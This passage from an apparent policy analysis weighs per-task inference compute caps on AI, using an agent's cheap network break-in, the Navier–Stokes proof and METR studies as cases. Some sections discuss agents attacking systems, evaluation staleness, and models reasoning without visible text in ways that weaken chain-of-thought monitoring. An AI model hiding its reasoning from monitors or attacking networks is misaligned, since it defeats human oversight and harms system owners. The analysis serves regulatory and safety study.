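| $1 million | 417 working days | over 3 years | 4×10^21 to 2×10^23 |

The second table applies the caps to known work and two invented projects, counting each whole effort as one task. The Euler figure is the earlier estimate of 740 million written tokens at $50 per million.

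| Work | Approximate cost | $100 cap | $10,000 cap | $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Zero Energy break-in | $168 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| o3 on one puzzle, larger budget | $4,560 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Euler result | $37,000 | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| Search for a rare security flaw (invented) | $50,000 | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| Protein design campaign (invented) | $60,000 | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
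| METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents | $400,000 | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| Navier–Stokes proof | $6.5 million | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

A **$100** cap is the only one of the three that would interfere with the break-in, but it would not be very effective. The quickest run cost about $50, and an attacker who reached the cap could continue in a new session for a few dollars' worth of notes. The cap would mostly burden honest users. A programmer who gave an agent a few days' work might have to divide it up and check each piece. A company could not lawfully run the $168 test on its own network. The AI Security Institute would have needed an exemption to find out that the attack was possible.

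A $10,000 cap would allow an attacker 59 attempts at $168 each, but a careful defender might need more. Suppose each run independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular well-hidden flaw. The defender would need 299 runs, or about $50,000, for a 95% chance of finding it, while the attacker could use any easier flaw that exists. The defender could argue that each run is a separate task, but under Aguirre's definition the runs would count together if an automated report combined their results.

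Drug and protein designers would have a similar problem, because they often generate many candidates and keep a few. If model use cost $30 for each of 2,000 candidates, a campaign would cost $60,000. The cap would also stop the Euler work and, in safety research, METR's investigation into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, since the investigators used AI to read most of the records.

A cap of **$1 million** would stop only the Navier–Stokes proof among the work in the table. It would not stop the break-in, which cost thousands of times less. It would affect very few users, mainly AI laboratories and their largest customers. It would protect only against a future danger that needs more than $1 million of inference, and nobody has documented one so far.

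All three results depend on which compute the law counts. In METR's July study, agents had continuous access to four servers of H100 chips, and experiments on those servers made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If the law counted only the model's inference, a $10,000 cap would allow a research run costing $33,000 to $100,000. If it counted all the compute behind the result, as Aguirre would, the same cap would leave only $1,000 to $3,000 for the model. Drug designers who use simulations or specialized biology software would face the same question.

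### Rules that stop less work

A regulator could require operators to report any task above a limit instead of stopping it. At its average pace and public prices, the Navier–Stokes run would have passed $10,000 in about eight minutes and $1 million in under 14 hours. A report due within two weeks, like the one the EU requires for large models, could have arrived after the proof. Reports would have to be automatic to give anyone time to step in. Even late reports would help regulators learn which kinds of work need large budgets, but a $168 break-in would fall below the limit and go unreported.

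If each large run needed a licence, the operator would have to show beforehand that the work was safe. But researchers often can't predict what a problem will need. OpenAI, for example, decided to concentrate its agents on Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result. A 30-day approval would also have taken eight times as long as the run. A regulator could instead license the operator once and let it approve its own runs under agreed conditions. This would be much faster, but it would favour companies that can afford lawyers and auditors. Licences would also widen a gap that Ord already expects inference scaling to create, in which richer users get more capable systems. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times more for the version of its models that used the most inference.

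A law could set lower caps for dangerous subjects, allowing $1 million for mathematics but $50 for breaking into networks. Providers would need to recognize the subject reliably. Suppose one task in a thousand involves hacking, and a classifier catches 95% of those tasks while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 tasks, it would flag 95 correctly and 999 wrongly. Most of the 999 might finish for less than $50 anyway, but long programming projects would not. A provider that can recognize a clearly criminal task should refuse it, not just limit its budget. The lower cap is most useful where small amounts of work are normal, as when a student practises on a few simulated machines, and large amounts are suspicious.

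Ansari discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim to require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI. For inference, a law could limit the checks to accounts that spend more than, say, $10,000 a month, so providers would have fairly few customers to check. Verified hospitals, universities and security firms could then receive higher limits. The attacker with $168 would fall below that threshold, so providers would have to require identification for risky subjects at any level of spending. Ansari notes that closed and open-weight models also need consistent treatment, because restrictions on one may move users to the other.

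The easiest way to protect valuable work is to exempt whoever does it, but the largest users of compute have the strongest claims to an exemption. An exemption for scientific research would have covered the whole Navier–Stokes run, and one for internal use would cover everything an AI company does before release. The AI Futures Project's idea of requiring companies to publish their safety research could help auditors check an exemption for that research. The same requirement would be dangerous for defensive security, because an early report could show attackers a flaw before anyone had fixed it. Exempt accounts would also become targets for theft.

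For hacking, checking identities and refusing plainly criminal requests together look more useful than any of the three caps, at least where a provider controls the model. For very large runs, requiring notice is the most sensible option, because governments know little about these runs and have no documented harm on which to base a ban.

### Few users, with unusual needs

A government could cap the compute spent on one task at $1 million and leave nearly everyone's work unchanged. About two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once in the week studied, and the median user's agents ran only intermittently. The median OpenAI researcher would need more than a year and a half of working days to use $1 million of compute. A cap this high would still give some protection against systems whose abilities nobody has tested at enormous budgets.

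The objection is that the number of users is a poor measure of the value of their work. The Navier–Stokes proof was a single project that settled a question open for about 90 years. Expensive runs can also give early warning. Ord argues that if the first human-level systems cost more to run than people earn, policymakers could see demonstrations and safety researchers could study the systems before they transformed the economy. A cap without an exception for testing would remove some of that warning.

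However, large budgets do not always buy much. METR's July study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. From six expensive agent runs, METR estimated the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement as the agent. Agents tend to be better value below that budget and people above it. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,000, even though METR spent more than $10,000 in all.

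METR's explanation is that an agent quickly finds the improvements within its reach, so running it twice as long does not yield twice as many. In July, a $10,000 cap would have had little effect on results in this contest. However, the human figure rests on two interviews and an AI judge's estimates, and the study predates GPT-6 Astra. The same cap looks more restrictive in mathematics, where OpenAI got its result only after spending millions.

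The objection to a cap is strongest for rare projects in which a single success is very valuable and a checker can recognize it. A regulator who set a high cap could allow appeals for such projects, though this would cause some delay. With a $100 cap, ordinary programming tasks would also need appeals, and no office could keep up with them.

### Testing at more than one budget

A regulator choosing a cap needs to know what models can do just below it and how quickly the danger grows above it. A test at one budget shows only what a model can do at that budget. If evaluators had given GPT-6.2 Astra $40 per attempt at Zero Energy, even its quickest successful run would have failed, and they might have reported that the network was safe. With a few hundred dollars per attempt, they would have found that it was unsafe.

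A company may test a model at a fixed compute budget before release and later sell it with a larger budget, which makes the safety assessment out of date even though the model has not changed. Caparelli Piochi calls this "evaluation staleness" in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper also notes that developers can stay below a training threshold and use inference to catch up with larger models, and that outside auditors cannot see the hidden reasoning of closed models. Even when the reasoning is visible, it may not reflect what produced the answer.

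The main example of catching up is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5×10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold. This is imperfect evidence about inference, because DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason. Caparelli Piochi also suggests that an agent's total inference can far exceed its model's training compute. That may be true of all a model's users together, but it is hardly true of one task. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have to process 17.5 trillion tokens to use as much compute as R1's training, more than a hundred times as many tokens as OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes.

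The paper proposes three reforms to address these gaps. First, developers would declare a per-call compute budget, with signed technical specifications and logs as evidence. Second, systems would be tested for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Third, developers would keep complete reasoning records for high-risk applications, show them to auditors on request, and disclose training methods that make written reasoning less faithful.

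The EU could add these requirements to its code of practice as technical annexes, and national AI safety institutes could add them to their test procedures. Caparelli Piochi argues that none of this has to wait for a scientific breakthrough. That is convincing for the first two reforms, but the third has limited value until researchers can tell whether a reasoning record is faithful, as Caparelli Piochi accepts.

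To help a regulator set a per-task cap, the second reform would also need to require tests below the largest permitted budget. A test at the largest budget shows whether the model is dangerous there, but not which smaller budget would be safer. The tests must also include the scaffold. In one of the paper's examples, a model passes a hacking test on its own at an ordinary budget, but once it can run code and search the web, it tries one line of attack after another and looks up newly disclosed flaws. An open-weight developer can't set a maximum budget for people who run the model themselves, so for these models the paper proposes only disclosure in the documentation.

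Evaluators are increasingly reporting how results vary with spending, but the practice is uneven. The AI Security Institute has compared results at different budgets on several tests, and ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's score and cost at six levels of effort. METR's July study plots each agent's progress against dollars spent and cites the AI researcher Noam Brown's call for benchmarks to report such curves. But the developers' reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used pass-or-fail thresholds based on human working time for some tests of AI research. METR criticizes pass-or-fail scoring for discarding information and says time horizons do not fully specify how much an agent may spend.

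The curves can also mislead, because METR recorded the best score each agent had reached so far, which can rise through luck alone. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the training program, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

One long run can give results for several budgets if the evaluator records progress along the way, although an agent that knows its budget is small may work differently. Ten runs of $10,000 each would cost $100,000 and give results for every smaller budget, while ten runs of $1 million each would cost $10 million. If all ten of those failed, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success was below about 26% per run.

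## How a fixed cap weakens as models become more efficient

The compute needed for a given result falls as models and methods improve, so a fixed cap allows AI systems to do more each year. There are four main causes. Newer models often need fewer tokens to solve the same problem. Developers find ways to process each token with fewer operations, and chip makers sell more computation per dollar. Developers can also train a model to do directly what an earlier one could do only with long reasoning or many attempts. How much each cause weakens the cap depends on what the law counts.

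| Cause | Cap in tokens | Cap in FLOP | Cap in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens for the same task | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens |
| Less compute per token | No change | Loosens | Loosens |
| Cheaper hardware | No change | No change | Loosens |
| Skills trained into the model | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens |

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware efficiency improved about 11-fold over the same period. A fixed budget in FLOP would therefore have covered 44 times as many of these training runs by 2019, and a fixed budget in money about 480 times as many, because the two gains multiply.

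Hardware has kept getting cheaper. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, by MIRI's figures, and Aguirre's figures imply about $50,000 for a B200 that does ten times the work. A dollar spent on a B200 buys about six times as much computation, though part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers.

### The cost of matching o3

The price of o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 fell sharply within a year. The table uses ARC Prize's latest cost estimates for o3.

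| System | Cost per puzzle for about 75% | Cost per puzzle for about 88% |
|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | $26 | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | $0.49 | |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, November 2025 | | about $44 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | | about $12 |

The cost of the higher score fell about 380-fold in a year, which *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* presents as a gain in computational efficiency. Much of the drop came from making far fewer parallel attempts than o3 did. At the price ARC Prize assumes for o3, $12 would buy 150,000 tokens, compared with the 57 million that o3 used. The first system to reach a score may use far more compute than the task requires, so costs can fall especially fast at first.

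The cost of reaching the lower score fell about 53-fold in 11 months. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), the forum post that gives the two Gemini results, uses the older estimate of $200 for o3, which would make the fall about 400-fold. The post's figure for the Deep Think cost is also only a presumption.

ARC Prize's yearly competition comes closer to testing a fixed cap. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page describes a limit of $50 of compute for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry of 2025 scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal reported that the best entry a year later scored 91.25%. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but the limit may have changed, because a later version of the leaderboard page mentions compute constraints without giving an amount.

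The competition limit also doesn't count the training that entrants do beforehand, and the 2025 winner relied heavily on synthetic training data. Chollet and colleagues warn that AI reasoning still depends on what the training data cover, so scores on a familiar kind of puzzle can be misleading. The cost of solving ARC puzzles may therefore fall faster than the cost of unfamiliar work.

Some of the best entries train during the test. One of them, CompressARC, takes a random network with only 76,000 parameters for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. A legal cap that counted only inference would miss this training, so the cap would need to count all computation done for the task, including training.

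### How fast a cap would have to fall

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability is falling. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that:

**capability = k × log(training compute) + b**

Here k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. With natural logarithms, the compute needed for the same capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

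If inference became more efficient at the same rate, a cap would have to fall sixfold in one year and 36-fold in two to stay equally strict. More generally, if efficiency improves by a factor g each year:

**cap after t years = original cap ÷ g^t**

The table applies this to four estimates, only one of which directly concerns the price of using AI.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Yearly factor | Cut needed after two years | Time to loosen tenfold |
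|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to train an image classifier | 1.7 | 3-fold | 51 months |
| Forethought | Cost of training a GPT-4-level model | 4 | 16-fold | 20 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability | 6 | 36-fold | 15 months |
| Roodman | Price of a given level of AI performance | 13 | 169-fold | 11 months |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of Llama models. The estimated yearly saving ranges from none to 50-fold, depending on the family.

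The rate for inference could also be higher or lower than the rate for training. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are often small and take little compute to run, so their estimate could be too low for inference. But they did not adjust for how much inference each model used on the benchmarks. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, so longer reasoning may explain some of the gain they credit to better training. If so, the compute needed per task has fallen more slowly than the estimate implies.

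Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes that many algorithmic improvements work better at larger training scales. In a hypothetical example, a mixture of experts saves almost nothing in a training run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. The measured yearly efficiency gain would have been smaller if companies had kept training compute constant. A cap on inference doesn't limit training compute, so companies would keep the full gain. More training compute also reduces the inference compute needed for the same result. Pistillo and Villalobos's general estimate is that each tenfold increase in training compute reduces it by a factor of 10 to 32. A fixed cap could therefore weaken even without better algorithms.

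Efficiency gains help honest users too. If the cap fell exactly as fast as the compute a task needs, users could still do today's work, but they could never take on tasks that would have exceeded the original cap. OpenAI's staff have responded to better agents by using much more compute rather than doing the same work with less. If other users do the same, a tightening cap would interfere with more legitimate work each year.

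### A training threshold that has already aged

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in the capabilities of AI models. Kaplan also revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone would miss them.

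Anthropic supported the California law, which the governor signed in September 2025. By June 2026 the company was recommending a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the law's, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the recommendation more credible.

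In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argued that such efficient training is bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. A reply pointed out that a claim about "most" models still allows for the largest ones to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that compute limits should be revised often than that they are useless.

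### Skills that move from inference into training

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a user's request, from inference during training, which a developer uses to improve the next model. A developer can let a model reason for a long time or make many attempts, then train a new model to reach the same answers without the extra compute. The new model can do even better when it reasons for a long time, and the developer can repeat the cycle, a process called iterated distillation and amplification.

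The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began with a random network and played games against itself, calling the network thousands of times to search ahead. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days, the program was rated 5,185 with search, far above the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

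A ban on searching during play would have lowered the finished program's rating by more than 2,000 points, so a cap at the time of use can still have a large effect. But the program would still have played at professional strength, using skill it gained from searches the developer had already run.

The full cycle is less certain to work for language models, and as of October 2025 Ord had not seen a laboratory use it successfully. A smaller version does work. Chollet and colleagues describe SOAR, which trains a language model on records of its own searches and improved open-source models' performance on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%.

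If the cap applied only to customers, a company could still use 10^22 FLOP to find solutions to hard problems, train its next model on them, and sell customers a model that solves similar problems within the cap. Extending the cap to the company's own work might not help much, because a training programme can consist of millions of small, separate attempts. To limit the programme's total compute, the law would have to treat the whole programme as one task.

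The EU's rules count this inference towards the training threshold. But Ord notes that oversight applies only when the company places the model on the EU market, so the company could improve its best internal model considerably before anyone outside knew.

### Reasoning that leaves no tokens

Token counts also leave out reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models better at predicting text in pretraining could do more reasoning without written steps. Some changes in architecture also increased this ability. The researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

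The effect on a compute cap depends on whether the reasoning a model does not write out takes extra compute. If better pretraining lets a model of the same size solve a problem with 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the task also takes about a tenth of the FLOP. Both a token cap and a FLOP cap then become about ten times looser for that task.

A model's architecture can also weaken a cap on tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped transformer", which runs each token through some of its layers repeatedly. If a model with N parameters ran all its layers four times, each token would take about 8N FLOP instead of 2N. A cap of 10 million tokens would then allow four times as much computation as a regulator using the 2N rule expected. A cap in FLOP would account for the loops if the operator reported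 them.

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers had already noticed Astra reasoning less in visible text. That observation alone cannot show whether the model does more with each operation or performs more operations per token. A regulator would need the model's design to tell which.

### Adjusting the cap

The simplest remedy is a law that lowers the cap on a schedule companies could plan for, such as sixfold every year. But if efficiency actually improved 13-fold a year, the cap would be nearly five times too loose after two years, and if it improved twofold, the cap would be nine times too strict. Across the full range that Ho and colleagues give, a sixfold schedule could be anywhere from 36 times too strict to about 70 times too loose.

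New capabilities arrive in jumps, and no one could have predicted the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from a steady yearly rate. A schedule for lowering the cap would also affect ordinary work soon. A $1 million cap that fell 13-fold a year would drop below $2,400, the median OpenAI researcher's current daily use, in about 28 months.

A regulator could instead test each new model on dangerous tasks with several amounts of compute and set its cap below the smallest amount that let it succeed. Weak and strong models could then have different caps. Ord says the EU's law already allows regulators to classify models by capability, while California's does not.

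OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a related approach for AI development. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text) and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but listed three weaknesses of using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the measured loss by altering how they train or test, and a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The table shows how poorly loss can track capability, as measured by an index Anthropic uses.

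| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3. Part of the difference probably comes from o1 and o3 reasoning for longer when answering, which pretraining loss cannot measure. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

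A cap tied to dangerous-task tests would avoid the problem with loss, because the tests would include the model's reasoning and scaffold. It would still depend on evaluators finding the method that needs the least compute before an attacker did. Chollet and colleagues report that an outside scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while increasing the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. They expect companies to build such methods into their own services, so the regulator would have to retest a model whenever a better scaffold appeared. Even with frequent testing, some dangerous and legitimate work would still need similar amounts of compute.

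### Slowing the gains themselves

Limits on research could make a cap weaken more slowly. Larsen and Dean's proposed limit on a company's research compute would also restrict the inference the company uses to build its next model, which a cap on customers does not restrict.

Davidson describes a common way to relate research to progress, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. If that ratio stayed constant, halving the growth rate of research inputs would reduce a sixfold yearly efficiency gain to about 2.4-fold. A fixed cap would then loosen tenfold in 31 months instead of 15. A constant ratio is doubtful, because companies with less compute would probably drop their least useful experiments first.

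Limits on the largest companies would also miss some of the progress. The teams that won prizes in the ARC Prize competition published their solutions, so anyone can build on them. Such work could continue on hardware too small for the rules to cover.

A regulator would also need to know whether progress was speeding up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their compute. A rise in automated research could be an early sign that a cap would soon weaken faster. These figures would be more useful for deciding when to retest models than for setting the cap, because none of them directly gives the right level.

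### What a temporary delay is worth

A cap that eventually fails can still delay a capability that first appears at high cost. If costs fall at a steady rate, the length of the delay is:

**delay in years = log(cost today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)**

At Roodman's 13-fold rate, a $1 million cap would delay work like the $6.5 million Navier–Stokes proof by about nine months. A $10,000 cap would delay it by about two and a half years, but it would stop far more legitimate work in the meantime.

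The history of o3 suggests that the real delay could be shorter. A cap of $100 per puzzle in December 2024 would have stopped o3's run, which cost $4,560 per puzzle. The formula predicts that a model could match o3's score within the cap about 18 months later. Gemini 3 Deep Think did so after 11 months, if the estimate of $44 per puzzle is right.

Even nine months could give companies time to fix software flaws and governments time to test defences or agree on stronger rules. Expensive capabilities also spread slowly at first. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. A cap would extend that early period by keeping even the richest customers from using the capability, though approved researchers could study it under an exemption.

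The argument for delay is strongest when a dangerous ability first appears in runs that use a great deal of compute and defenders know what to prepare for. It does not apply to the Zero Energy break-in, which took little compute for the first models that managed it. And if the cap covered only customers, the developer could use a compute-heavy ability from the start, including to build a model that needs little compute for it.
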